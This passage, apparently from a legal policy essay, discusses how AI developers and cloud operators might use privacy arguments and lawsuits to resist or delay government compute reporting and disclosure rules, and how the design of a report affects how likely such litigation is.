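Companies could also object too much. Brennan-Marquez compares technology companies' privacy arguments to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which a bakery owner persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours, partly by appealing to the workers' own freedom. A cloud operator could similarly invoke its customers' privacy to block a report meant to protect the public from dangerous AI.

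Recent Supreme Court decisions give companies other arguments. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that these decisions have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI developers have already begun to contest disclosure laws. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law took trade secrets and compelled speech.

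A company can also benefit from a lawsuit without winning a final judgment. The preliminary ruling for Airbnb had kept New York's law out of force for 13 months when the judge paused the case. If a quarterly compute reporting requirement were delayed that long, the government would miss at least four reports, and AI developers can train several generations of a model in that time.

This danger is smaller for a well-designed report. The formula predicts few lawsuits over a duty that takes each company a few hundred hours a year and drives no customers away. It predicts more lawsuits over a broad duty, and judges would have better reasons to take those objections seriously. An association could still challenge an undemanding report on behalf of many companies, perhaps to discourage stricter rules later, but it would have to explain how the report harmed its members.

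The formula also suggests that companies could resist too much in some cases and too little in others. An industry might spend heavily to fight a public safety report that threatened its sales, while its members quietly obeyed secret demands about individual customers.
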